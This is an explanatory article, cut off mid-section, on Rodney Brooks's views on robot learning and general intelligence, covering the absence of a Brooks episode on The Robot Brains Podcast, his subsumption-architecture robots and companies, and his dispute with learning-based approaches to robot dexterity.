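# Rodney Brooks and The Robot Brains Podcast: what is on record of his views on robot learning and general intelligence

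## What the podcast's catalogue shows, and where Brooks did speak

Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted *The Robot Brains Podcast*, a series of interviews about artificial intelligence and robotics, from March 2021 to August 2023. Its catalogue lists no episode with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of several robot companies. Brooks doubts that machines with general intelligence are near. He has given his views on robot learning and general intelligence in interviews with other hosts and in his own essays.

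Brooks is not among the guests in the fullest dated list of the series, *Explorez tous les épisodes de The Robot Brains Podcast*, from the French-language podcast directory My Podcast Data. The episode descriptions there don't mention him either. The list has two trailers and 65 episodes, which ran over three seasons from 22 March 2021 to 17 August 2023. Geoffrey Hinton had three episodes and everyone else had one, so the series had 63 guests.

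Nothing suggests that the show has resumed. On its hosting service, the page of The Robot Brains Podcast still had Malik's episode as the latest in March 2026. In June 2026 the directory Play Podcasts' *The Robot Brains Podcast* still had 67 entries, with nothing new in over a year. (Play Podcasts counts 67 episodes plus two trailers. That is a slip, since the 67 include the trailers.)

This is good evidence but not proof. Producers sometimes withdraw an episode or leave it unlisted, and the show had a YouTube channel, where a conversation could have appeared as video only. Web searches in December 2026 found no such recording. Unless a recording or transcript is found, any remark Brooks supposedly made to Abbeel on the show has no source.

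### Who did appear

*Listen to The Robot Brains, Pieter Abbeel's New Podcast* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, described the new show as one where Abbeel hosts leading experts in AI robotics. The trailer used grander language, describing a mission to create "conscious computers, mindful machines and rational robots".

The guest list in My Podcast Data leans towards people who train neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data. Besides Hinton, it includes Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Several guests had professional ties to Abbeel. Peter Chen and Rocky Duan ran his company Covariant with him, the investor Mike Volpi sat on its board, Sergey Levine was a close collaborator, and Cathy Wu was a former student. Abbeel also spoke to a wide range of other guests, including technology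 chiefs at Etsy and Spotify, a researcher working on methane from cows and, for under 18 minutes, an astronaut aboard the International Space Station.

Some guests came from the older, industrial side of robotics. Marc Segura was a managing director at ABB, one of the largest makers of factory robots, and Raffaello D'Andrea came from the drone company Verity and, before it, Kiva Systems. Others raised doubts, including Missy Cummings, a former military pilot who has pressed for stricter safety controls on autonomous vehicles, and Yejin Choi, who discussed what ChatGPT could not yet do. Malik's closing episode was about building AI from the ground up, with sensing and movement before language, which is close to subjects Brooks has discussed elsewhere. So the show covered questions that matter to Brooks, but other people answered them.

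### The two men

Brooks took degrees in pure mathematics at Flinders University in South Australia and a PhD in computer science at Stanford in 1981. According to his own biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he held research posts at Carnegie Mellon and MIT and a faculty position at Stanford before joining the MIT faculty in 1984. From 1997 to 2007 he directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He is also a founder of iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust AI, and was still chief technology officer of Robust AI as of August 2026. His honours include the 1991 Computers and Thought Award, a prize of the main international AI conference, and the 2023 Founders Medal of the engineers' institute IEEE. He no longer has students or a research group at MIT. He is writing a book that he calls his magnum opus, but he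 tells readers not to expect it soon.

Abbeel directs the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab and co-directs the university's wider AI laboratory, according to VentureBeat's *Pieter Abbeel, Berkeley Robot Learning Lab*. He has founded Gradescope, whose software helps teachers grade homework and exams; Berkeley Open Arms, which makes low-cost robot arms; and Covariant, which applies AI to automation in warehouses and factories. He joined Amazon in 2024 with other Covariant founders, in a deal that also gave Amazon a licence to Covariant's software, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put him in charge of the frontier model research team, which builds the company's base AI model. He was also to continue working on robotics, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Reorganization Combines AI, Silicon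 and Quantum Computing*. In its announcement Amazon credited Covariant with the first commercial foundation model for robotics. Such a model is a single large neural network, trained on varied data, that controls robots across many tasks.

Both men have a commercial interest in this debate. Abbeel's companies and his post at Amazon depend on the promise of learning systems, while Brooks is an officer of a robotics company that competes for customers and money in a market where many companies make such promises. Their arguments should not be discounted for this, but it is a reason to prefer claims that someone can check.

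### The interviews Brooks gave

Brooks gives his fullest account of his career in conversation in episode 217 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which came out on 3 September 2021 and runs for two and a half hours. According to the published chapter times, the episode spends about 33 minutes on brains and computers, 27 on iRobot, 21 on Brooks's first robots, 20 on self-driving cars and 11 on his predictions.

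This makes the interview good evidence of how Brooks tells his own story, with the usual caution about anyone's memory of events decades ago, and of what he thought about driverless cars and AI forecasts in the late summer of 2021. It doesn't show what he thinks of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than a year later. In his introduction, Fridman calls Brooks a great engineer of real-world systems who is unafraid of controversial opinions, and adds that he disagrees with some of Brooks's criticism of AI. Those words come from an unofficial transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode that misspells Fridman's name, so anyone quoting Brooks from it should check the audio.

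Brooks discussed his more recent thinking in *Robots Need Physical, Not Just Artificial, Intelligence*, an episode of *Brains and Machines* dated 3 January 2025. He and the host, Sunny Bains of University College London, talked about bottom-up and top-down approaches to robotics and AI. Roughly, bottom-up work starts from sensing and moving, and top-down work starts from abstract reasoning and planning. The episode lasts just under 49 minutes, including a follow-up discussion between Giulia D'Angelo of the Czech Technical University in Prague and Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University. It is the best of the interviews for the argument that intelligence needs a body, made when chatbots were already widespread. It has no published transcript. *Brains and Machines* is a different programme from Abbeel's similarly named show.

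Brian Heater, a journalist who covers robots, interviewed Brooks for the fourth episode of his series, *Automated with Brian Heater*. The episode, *Rodney Brooks on Robotics, AI, and the Future of Automation*, covers humanoid robots, AI hype and the future of automation, and is the most direct of the three on current robot products. Heater writes that he goes to Brooks when he wants "an automation reality check", so the interview is unlikely to be hostile. The episode notes give no date, but episode 31 advertised a gathering on Wednesday 8 April, which fits 2026. If the show came out about weekly, episode 4 dates from roughly autumn 2025. Unlike Bains's programme, Heater's offers transcripts.

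Two older interviews are useful mainly for showing how long Brooks has held his views. After On's *Episode 23* is a podcast conversation about the present and future of robotics and AI. In a shorter interview, broadcast by the Boston public radio station WBUR on 1 June 2016 (WBUR, 2016), Brooks said he was less optimistic than some people about fully self-driving cars arriving everywhere soon. He also dismissed worries about superintelligent robots, saying that robots were not yet close to being even poorly intelligent.

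On most points his essays are better evidence than any of these interviews, because he chose the words himself and each piece is dated. He posted *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, for example, on 5 May 2025. His blog goes back to January 2017, had new posts as late as August 2026 and has a separate category for predictions with a year attached, so that readers can later mark them right or wrong. The interviews add the history and the occasional follow-up question.

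### The terms, and a robot that puts away mugs

Much of the disagreement between Brooks and researchers like Abbeel is about where a robot's behaviour should come from. Suppose a robot arm has to lift mugs out of a dishwasher rack and stand them on a shelf.

One way to build it is with engineered behaviour, which people design and program rule by rule or module by module. One module finds the rim of the mug in the camera image, another moves the gripper to a point just above it, and a third closes the fingers until a sensor registers a certain force. If the mug slips, another rule makes the gripper open its fingers, back off and try again. When the arm drops a mug, an engineer can often trace the fault to a particular rule and fix it. The approach is weak when the robot meets a mug that nobody anticipated, such as a greasy one with no handle.

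A program acquires learned behaviour from examples or through trial and error. To supply the examples, a person might steer the arm by remote control through the whole job several hundred times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Nobody writes a rule for slipping, so if the arm recovers from a slip, that is probably because some of the recorded mugs slipped and the person dealt with it. Such a system may cope with a new mug if it is similar enough to those in the recordings, but when the system fails, there is no single line of code to fix. Many robots combine the two approaches, using a learned program to find the mug and an engineered one to move the arm.

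The learned part usually relies on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numerical weights to fit data. The first layer takes the brightness values of the camera image, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple cut-off to each sum and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The last layer outputs a movement for the arm. The weights start out random, so the movement is useless at first. The training program compares it with the movement the person made at that moment and computes an error, such as the squared difference between the two. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a very large number of these corrections, the network's movements come close to the person's.

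Reinforcement learning doesn't require a person to copy. The program learns by trial and error, using a reward signal. For example, the arm might score 1 when a mug ends up standing on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The program tries slightly different movements and makes the ones that led to reward more likely next time. Cathy Wu, on Abbeel's podcast in February 2022, described reinforcement learning as being about "how agents learn from experience and in particular through trial and error". The two methods combine readily, in which case reinforcement learning improves a deep neural network. With a real arm, every attempt takes time and the early attempts break mugs.

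Brooks keeps a collection of historical papers online. In MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks Bio*, he credits the term "machine learning" to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on playing checkers and "reinforcement learning" to Donald Michie's 1963 paper on tic-tac-toe.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it is the basis of current chatbots and AI agents. It can write a sensible list of steps for clearing a dishwasher, including checking that the mugs are dry, but squeezing a wet mug with the right force is a different skill. Much of the dispute over robot learning is about whether the methods that worked for text will also work for robot hands.

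General intelligence is the ability to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. A robot arm that can handle only mugs does not have it, even if it never drops one. Brooks made the same point on WBUR, where he said that a program that plays one game cannot play any other and does not even know that it is playing a game. Speakers differ over whether physical skill counts and how well a machine must perform. Abbeel discussed the subject on his podcast with LeCun in 2021 and with Richard Socher, the founder of the search company You.com, in 2023. At Amazon, Abbeel's model team works in an organisation called "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence.

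## The robots and companies Brooks built

Brooks has spent about four decades building robots, first in a laboratory and then to sell. Most of the robots' behavior was designed by people rather than learned. He recounts this history in his 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Papers and press reports from the time match the dates he gives well, but match his prices less closely.

### Adelaide and Stanford

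Brooks grew up in Adelaide. He still has two children's books from 1961, one about electricity and one about "giant brains" and robots, and he was building simple circuits by the age of eight or nine. One early machine could learn, in a small way. He used the wells of an ice cube tray as cells and nails as electrodes, and a voltage across a well slowly grew a bridge of copper, so he could teach the tray a simple network. At twelve he wired old telephone switchboard switches into a machine that, he says, could always win at tic-tac-toe. (Two careful players always draw, so presumably it never lost.)

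He arrived at Stanford in 1977 to work on computer vision and shared an office with Hans Moravec, who was building his first mobile robot. Moravec's paradox is that reasoning is easy to program, while seeing and moving, which any toddler can do, are hard. Brooks told Fridman that he sees no paradox, because perception and movement evolved over some 600 million years and language over perhaps a couple of hundred thousand.

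Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, had already concluded from a similar timetable that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. He also raised the objection that evolution may have sped up because symbols were such a good invention, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols. He answered that mobile robots of the 1980s that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own.

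### Subsumption architecture

In the mid-1980s, most builders of mobile robots used a chain of stages: sense, build a model, plan, act. To cross a room, the robot took readings, worked out where everything stood, searched for a route and followed it. The robot could do nothing until every stage had been built. It was also slow, and if somebody moved a chair while it was planning, the plan was out of date before the robot started to move. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes a "running researcher syndrome", in which the researcher has to chase the robot to hit the emergency stop.

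Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the control system into layers by behaviour instead. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the second makes it wander, and the third makes it explore. He listed eight layers, up to reasoning about how objects behave, though he had only the first two working and the third under way. The engineer builds the bottom layer, debugs it thoroughly and never changes it. Each new layer goes on top, and all the layers run at once.

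A layer contains small programs called finite state machines. Each program is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages travel along fixed "wires". There is no shared memory and no central program.

A higher layer can override a lower one in two ways:

- **Suppression** acts on a wire going into a lower module. For a set time, the higher layer's messages replace the ones that would normally arrive.
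- **Inhibition** acts on a wire coming out of a lower module and simply blocks its messages for a while.

In both cases the lower layer keeps computing. In the later robots an override lasted about 0.08 seconds (two ticks of a 0.04-second clock), so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashed or had nothing to send, the lower layer regained control when the override expired. A fault in a higher layer therefore tended to make the robot less capable, whereas in the older chain a fault could leave the robot doing nothing.

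### Allen

Allen was the first robot to use the design. It was about 43 centimetres across and 76 high, with a ring of twelve sonars, each of which timed the echo of a pulse of sound to measure distance. Most of the computing happened off board, on a Lisp machine linked by radio. (These were early personal computers that cost about $100,000 each, and Brooks remembers coming in early to get one for the day.)

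Allen's lowest layer treats each sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle, with a strength of 1 divided by the square of the distance. If a chair stands 1 metre to the east and a wall 2 metres to the north, the chair pushes west with strength 1 and the wall pushes south with strength 1/4. The combined push is √(1² + 0.25²), or about 1.03, pointing 14 degrees south of west. Allen turns on the spot and rolls that way. After a metre the chair's push has fallen to about 1/4, and when the total drops below a threshold, Allen stops. A separate reflex halts it if something appears directly ahead while it is moving.

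With this layer alone, Allen sat in an open space until somebody approached, then scurried off. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

The second layer picks a random heading about every ten seconds. Suppose it picks north, with strength 1. It adds this to the pushes calculated by the lower layer. The push of 1/4 south reduces the northward pull to 3/4, and the chair still contributes 1 west. The sum has a strength of 1.25 and points about 37 degrees north of west, so Allen moves partly north while avoiding the chair. This new command suppresses the lower layer's escape command before it reaches the module that turns the robot. The lower layer still calculates the pushes, because the second layer needs them, and the halt reflex works as before.

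The third layer looks for a distant place that seems reachable and replaces the random heading with one towards it. Obstacles can still push Allen off its line, so this layer tracks the robot's actual movement with the wheel counters and corrects the heading. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then cancelled out, and Allen sat still until another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal.

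Brooks (1985), a memo with the same title as the 1986 paper, presented only a simulated robot. By the 1986 paper, the real robot had spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks admitted that the moving obstacles had been deliberately kept slow. He had also planned to give the third layer stereo vision, but it wasn't ready, so the layer used sonar. The results were encouraging for a new idea, but the test was fairly easy.

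### "The world is its own best model"

In 1990, Brooks gave the approach its slogan, "the world is its own best model". Unlike a robot's internal map, the world is always current and complete, so the robot should keep looking at it "appropriately and often enough".

Herbert, a later robot, collected empty soda cans from people's desks. It took this approach furthest, because none of its behaviours sent messages to any other. A laser system lined the robot up with a can and did nothing else. The arm's program monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever anything broke an infrared beam between them. So if a person handed Herbert a can, it would take it and draw in its arm as if it had found the can itself.

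### Genghis

Genghis had six legs and twelve motors to coordinate, whereas steering Allen only required choosing a direction. Genghis weighed about a kilogram, and a small MIT team finished it twelve weeks after conceiving it. Brooks and Flynn (1989) give its basic rules in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*. If a leg is up, it swings forward and also comes down. If a leg is forward, the other five move back a little. Another module lifts the legs in sequence. Each lift triggers a swing, the five legs on the ground push back to move the body forward, and the raised leg comes down again. Of the 57 state machines in the final network, 48 were six copies of the same eight machines, one set for each leg, and only five had any central role.

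Further layers handled rough ground, and Brooks (1989) measured the effect of two of them in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*. Genghis walked over a single obstacle 5 centimetres high while a sensor recorded how much its body pitched forwards and backwards. The standard deviation of the readings over 12 seconds was 3.59 with simple walking. It fell to 2.33 when he added a rule that eased off any leg under too much load, and to 1.92 when he added another that corrected a fault in the first. For side-to-side roll, it fell from 0.62 to 0.45 with the first rule and barely changed with the second. The top layers kept Genghis still until a person walked past, then made it follow that person.

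So the method could coordinate many motors, and each layer could improve on the last without anyone rewriting the earlier ones. The test had one obstacle and didn't compare the robot with a centrally planned walker, so it is weak evidence that the approach was better than the alternatives. Brooks also didn't present engineered behaviour as the whole of intelligence. He opened the paper by pointing out that animals are born with a good deal of skill, which evolved over a very long time and gives later learning a structure to work within.

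### The trouble with memory and plans

Critics usually object that subsumption scales poorly to tasks that need memory and planning. Gat, who worked on a competing design at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought the approach had reached a "capability ceiling" with Herbert. He knew of no record of Herbert fetching a can from start to finish without a fault.

Gat's best example is about memory. A sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away, so the wall disappears from the readings. A robot that remembers the wall will still keep clear of it, but one that uses only its current readings may drive into it. Gat also quoted another researcher, Hartley, who had found that higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer can require redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that the same sensor readings can call for different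 actions, depending on what the robot was doing before.

Brooks had answered an earlier form of this objection in 1990. He argued that, in fairness, his robots should be allowed to improve gradually, since nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, and an elephant is worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. He also gave a counterexample, Toto, a robot that built maps. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused behaviour began to represent that place and linked to the behaviours representing neighbouring places. When somebody chose a destination by pressing a button, a signal spread from that place through the links and guided the robot there, although no part of the program held the whole route.

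Toto shows that a layered robot can have memory and find its way. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about complexity, and Brooks himself listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem. Around 1991 three groups independently arrived at a compromise, with fast reactions at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a sequencer in between to choose which reactions to use. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of the groups. Gat called this design the de facto standard by 1998. He had an interest in saying so because one of the three designs was his own, but Connell's decision to add a planner supports his claim. Brooks changed direction as well. In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), Brooks and Stein proposed a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn from bodily experience and work up to more abstract tasks.

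### iRobot and the Roomba

Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with two MIT graduates, including Colin Angle, who had done much of the electronics for Genghis. Brooks was its chief technology officer until 2008 and sat on its board until 2011, according to Robohub's *Rethink Robotics with Rodney Brooks* (2012).

He told Fridman that iRobot went through 14 failed business models before 2002, when it had two successes in one year. One was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The company wanted to sell it in shops for $200, when a competing machine from Electrolux cost €2,000. That left about 50 cents for the computer. Brooks visited small chip companies in Taiwan and Hong Kong, some of which made parts for handheld games and musical birthday cards, and found a chip with 512 bytes of working memory. Genghis had about twice that. He doesn't say how closely the Roomba's program followed the subsumption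 papers, but years of building robots with very little computing power had clearly prepared him well. iRobot built 70,000 Roombas, three times as many as its board had authorised, and sold them all between 18 September and Christmas 2002.

Brooks is proudest of the robots iRobot sent to help shut down the Fukushima nuclear plant after the accident in March 2011. By then the company had about 6,500 robots dealing with roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly under remote control, and nine years of experience in harsh conditions. He contrasts iRobot's machines with Honda's walking robot, which had attracted far more attention but was no use at Fukushima because it had never been used in the field.

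In 2021 he also described it as a weakness that the Roomba was still iRobot's main product after nearly 20 years. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022, according to WBUR's *Mass.-based iRobot files for bankruptcy protection; will be taken private under restructuring* (2025), but the deal fell through. Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reported that iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan that wiped out its common stock. It had sold more than 50 million robots by then, according to Bondoro's *iRobot*, a case summary that attributes the filing to competition, economic pressures and the lost Amazon deal. On 23 January 2026 iRobot (2026) announced that Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its robots and had lent it money, now owned all of iRobot.

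### Rethink Robotics and Baxter

In 2008 Brooks and Ann Whittaker founded Heartland Robotics, which they renamed Rethink Robotics in 2012. Ordinary factory arms worked inside cages because they could injure people. Brooks wanted a $3,000 arm that was safe to stand beside and that a worker could teach by demonstration. He meant to sell it to businesses that would otherwise never own a robot.

The arm had a spring between each motor and the joint it moved, an arrangement called a series elastic actuator. The stretch of the spring showed how hard the arm was pushing, so the arm could stop when it bumped into someone. It could also slide a part along a surface until the part dropped into place, as a person would. A conventional arm goes to an exact position and relies on the part being there.

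Brooks attributes the failure to a chain of decisions. "I let myself be talked out of what I wanted to do," he told Fridman. The prototypes had cheap plastic gears, which turned unevenly and made the force hard to control. An engineer promised metal gears in six weeks, but they took two years. Then the chief executive wanted two arms. Baxter came out in 2012 at $25,000, and at that price the only interested buyers were factories that already had robots and expected an arm to return to the same spot within a tenth of a millimetre. Rethink built them a more precise one-armed robot, Sawyer, which Brooks says cost $35,000. Its new gears also turned unevenly, which took another two years to deal with.

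When the money ran low, Rethink looked for a buyer. Brooks says every group of investors included Chinese money and withdrew because it feared CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. One of the last two bidders pushed the other out, let Rethink run out of cash, and then bought its assets for a thirtieth of its earlier offer. Rethink closed on 3 October 2018, having lost $150 million of investors' money.

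*Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, supports much of this. Paul Maeder, an investor who sat on Rethink's board, confirmed that its preferred buyer was Chinese and backed out over CFIUS. (The committee seems never to have ruled on a sale.) But Maeder puts Sawyer's price at about $26,000 with accessories, well below Brooks's figure, and he blames the springs, which he said were "probably not the best idea in the world". They made precision hard to achieve, and Rethink couldn't remove them without starting again. Customers also cared less than Rethink had hoped about retraining a robot quickly, because factories seldom change their production lines. One metal fabricator sold its two Baxters after they kept missing their marks. According to Process Online's *Cobot pioneer Rethink Robotics closes down* (2018), Scott Eckert, then Rethink's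 chief executive, said only that the company "didn't quite achieve the market success we had intended".

After Rethink Robotics closed, the German group Hahn bought its patents and designs. The brand later passed to United Robotics Group, which relaunched it in September 2024 with machines from a German start-up. Demaitre (2025) reported in *Rethink Robotics shuts down* that the machines weren't ready, the group's investors pulled out, and Rethink shut down again in 2025.

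### Cost, reliability and customers

Brooks told Fridman that robot companies fail because founders overestimate what they can deliver, they get the price wrong, and customers have their own expectations. He said he had suffered from all three and had failed more often than he had succeeded.

What Brooks says about price fits the Roomba better than it fits Rethink, which lost to a company that charged more. Universal Robots, a Danish firm, sold arms from around $50,000 and had sales of nearly $250 million in 2018, according to ASME. Its arms were both precise and safe to work beside, which seems to have mattered more to factories than Rethink's lower price. This supports Brooks's point about customers' expectations, the best-supported part of his lesson. He may be right that a much cheaper plastic arm would have found different buyers, but Rethink never sold one. He had seen the risk in 2012,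 when he said that nobody knew whether buyers would accept the measures on which Baxter did well.

iRobot's bankruptcy is harder to use for or against him, since he had left the board 14 years earlier. It does suggest that a cheap, dependable robot gives a company only temporary protection, because competitors can learn to make one too. And since none of these companies sold a comparable robot with learned behaviour alongside its engineered ones, their fortunes say little about which kind works better.

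Brooks's current company, Robust AI, has changed its plans several times. He founded it in 2019 with Anthony Jules, whom he knew from MIT, to make software that he compared to a video game engine for training robots. During the pandemic they turned to robots that disinfect surfaces. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) describes the company's product as of November 2026, a robot called Carter that looks like a utility cart. Carter moves goods around warehouses and factories and helps people pick items and stock shelves. It has an AI vision system, wheels that let it move immediately in any direction, and a handlebar that senses force, so a worker can push it aside with one hand. Like Baxter, it is meant to be easy to work beside, but it doesn't have to place parts to within a tenth of a millimetre. Winn, writing for MIT's own news service, reports that customers are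 using Carter but gives no figures for sales or breakdowns.

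## Whether robots can learn to use their hands

Brooks and the researchers who favour learned behaviour disagree most plainly about dexterity, the skilled handling of objects with hands or grippers, including the use of touch and force. Brooks set out his side in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. Humanoid companies promise a machine that can take over a person's manual job without anyone rearranging the job. Brooks agrees that this requires hands about as good as a person's, but he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such hands within decades.

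Brooks criticises two companies by name, Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoid robots. He wasn't answering Abbeel. Abbeel's position has to come from separate sources, mainly his research papers and what Covariant built, so neither man made the comparison that follows.

Heinrich Ernst used a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks at MIT in 1961. A few years later engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart. It is still the most common robot hand. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

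The newer approach is to train a neural network on recordings of a person steering the robot, as in the example of the mugs. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on its limits. It works for folding towels, where the robot only has to pinch, pull and let go. But the person steering can't feel the forces at the robot's wrist, has no sense of touch through its fingers and can do little more with them than open and close them. Holson guesses, from watching videos, that the robots are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. (Rethink's factory customers needed far better.)

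Figure and Tesla moved even further from using touch. Figure announced in September 2025 that it would teach its robots new skills from first-person video of people doing everyday things. Tesla had workers fold T-shirts and pick up objects while wearing a rig with five cameras. Brooks thinks such video leaves out the most important information, which is touch.

### What speech, pictures and text had

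The companies hope to repeat deep learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and text, where it beat older methods once researchers stopped writing rules and let large networks learn from large collections of data. Brooks doesn't dispute this, and admits that the change made his head spin too. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from such cases in 2019 that methods exploiting computing power tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. Brooks replied six days later that people had still built in a good deal, including the form in which the network receives its data.

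A microphone's signal, for example, might reach the computer as 16,000 numbers a second, but speech systems have seldom learned from those numbers directly. Software first boosts the high frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants. It then cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 numbers each, and measures the strength of each frequency band. Much of this technique comes from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls on a wire and had to find out which parts of the signal a listener needs.

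A camera delivers its readings as one long stream, and software arranges them into a grid that puts neighbouring points back beside each other. A convolutional network, the type behind the breakthrough in image labelling, then applies the same small sets of weights across the whole grid, so if it has learned to recognise a cat in the lower left of a picture, it can also recognise one in the top middle. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed such a network by 1979, drawing on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats and monkeys.

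Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words such as "ing". English needs about 50,000 of them. GPT-3 first turns each token into 12,288 numbers, and tokens with similar uses get similar numbers. Software works out both the tokens and the numbers from the data, but people designed the scheme.

Telephones, cameras and writing let people hear, see or read things from another place or time. If a person can follow the recording, it contains enough to learn from. But nobody can record everything a hand feels as it fastens a button and play it back to someone else, so there is no large archive of touch to train robots on, and nobody knows quite what such a recording should contain.

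Brooks's argument about the missing archive is stronger than his argument about engineering. Many newer image models have dropped convolution and build in much less about how pictures work, and some speech models learn from the raw sound wave. More data made up for less engineering, much as Sutton would have predicted, but those models had an archive to learn from.

One reader of the essay raised a more awkward parallel with language models. They became fluent from text alone, although sceptics had long thought this impossible because words refer to things that a program has never seen or felt. Brooks acknowledges that almost nobody expected it. Perhaps enough video would likewise teach robots to use their hands. But a language model learns from text and produces text, while a robot that learns from video has to produce forces, which the video doesn't show. For example, a video of a hand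 gripping an egg safely can look identical to one of a hand about to break it.

### How much a hand feels

Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect the skin stretching. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect length and tension.

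His best illustration is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to get a match out of a box and light it. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the one she finally gets. She needs about four times as long, although she can see what she is doing and still has feeling in the rest of her hand.

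This shows how much a practised person relies on touch, but it is weaker evidence about robots. The woman had just lost a sense she had used all her life, and a robot that never had it might learn another way to do the job. She also eventually lit the match. In the comments, a reader mentioned another woman, born without a sense of touch, who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and isn't enough for factory work or nursing. He added that a person without touch couldn't reach into a bag pocket, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one.

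His replies to readers also narrow the claim in the essay's title. He told one reader that he objected to learning from ordinary colour cameras alone, not to robots with other kinds of sensor. He speaks well of a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, sensors on the robot hand record what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks considers this a step beyond video, but still far from capturing everything a person does. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

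He also thinks researchers are training robots to learn the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, the program usually learns which action to take for each set of sensor readings. Brooks suspects that people using their hands follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. He suggests the plan might be a finite state machine, which he used to control Genghis's legs.

### A toddler and a box of locks

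Brooks had made a related complaint about trial and error on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021. His grandson, aged 16 months, had gone up to a window of a kind he had never seen, pushed it with one hand and turned the handle with the other. At 18 months the boy got a box with many different locks. He didn't poke every surface at random, but found the mechanism of each lock and explored that. Brooks accepted that reinforcement of some sort was going on, but something had already cut down the number of things to try. He contrasted this with a visit to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where robot arms made by Rethink were bashing around in the next room to learn by reinforcement. (DeepMind wouldn't let him see them.)

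Fridman suggested that the child might be running thousands of trials in his imagination. Brooks thought that possible but said he would be "incredibly surprised". The anecdote doesn't show which of them is right, since nobody knows what the boy had already tried with other handles. But it illustrates a real weakness in learning from nothing, which robot researchers have largely moved away from. Google's current robot models, for example, build on a network that has already learned from text and images.

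Brooks was similarly doubtful about how well learned skills carry over to new conditions. He once asked people at DeepMind how AlphaGo, their program for the board game Go, would have done on a board of 21 by 21 lines instead of the usual 19 by 19. They told him it would have failed totally, whereas a human player could have carried on. Fridman answered that DeepMind's later programs generalised better.

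He also questions whether the computer is a good model of the brain. Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on human clerks who followed rules with pencil and paper. That definition led to a powerful technology, but this doesn't show that brains work the same way. When somebody hits a drum, some points on its surface stay still. A computer could calculate where they are, but the drum doesn't have to calculate anything. Brooks suspects that intelligence may depend on the rest of the body as well as the brain, a theme he returned to on Brains and Machines in 2025. But he told Fridman that he didn't know what should replace computation as an explanation. The argument is a weak objection to robot learning, because a computer can imitate a drum well enough for most purposes.

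### Abbeel's case for learning

Abbeel has built robots with both kinds of behaviour. In 2010 his group at Berkeley had a robot fold 50 out of 50 towels it had never handled before. Each towel took more than 20 minutes. People had designed most of the method, including the geometry for finding a towel's corners in camera images.

At Stanford, he, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng had already taught a model helicopter to do aerobatics from a human pilot's demonstrations. No flight was perfect, but the pilot made different errors each time, so the program could estimate the manoeuvre he had been aiming for. It also learned how the helicopter responded to its controls. The helicopter then flew some manoeuvres better than the pilot had. This is an exception to Holson's point that a robot can only do as well as the person steering it.

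With simple imitation, a small error puts the robot's arm in a position slightly different from any in the recordings, where the network is more likely to make another error. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake from which the arm can't recover, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Reinforcement learning can help, because the robot practises in the situations that its own mistakes produce.

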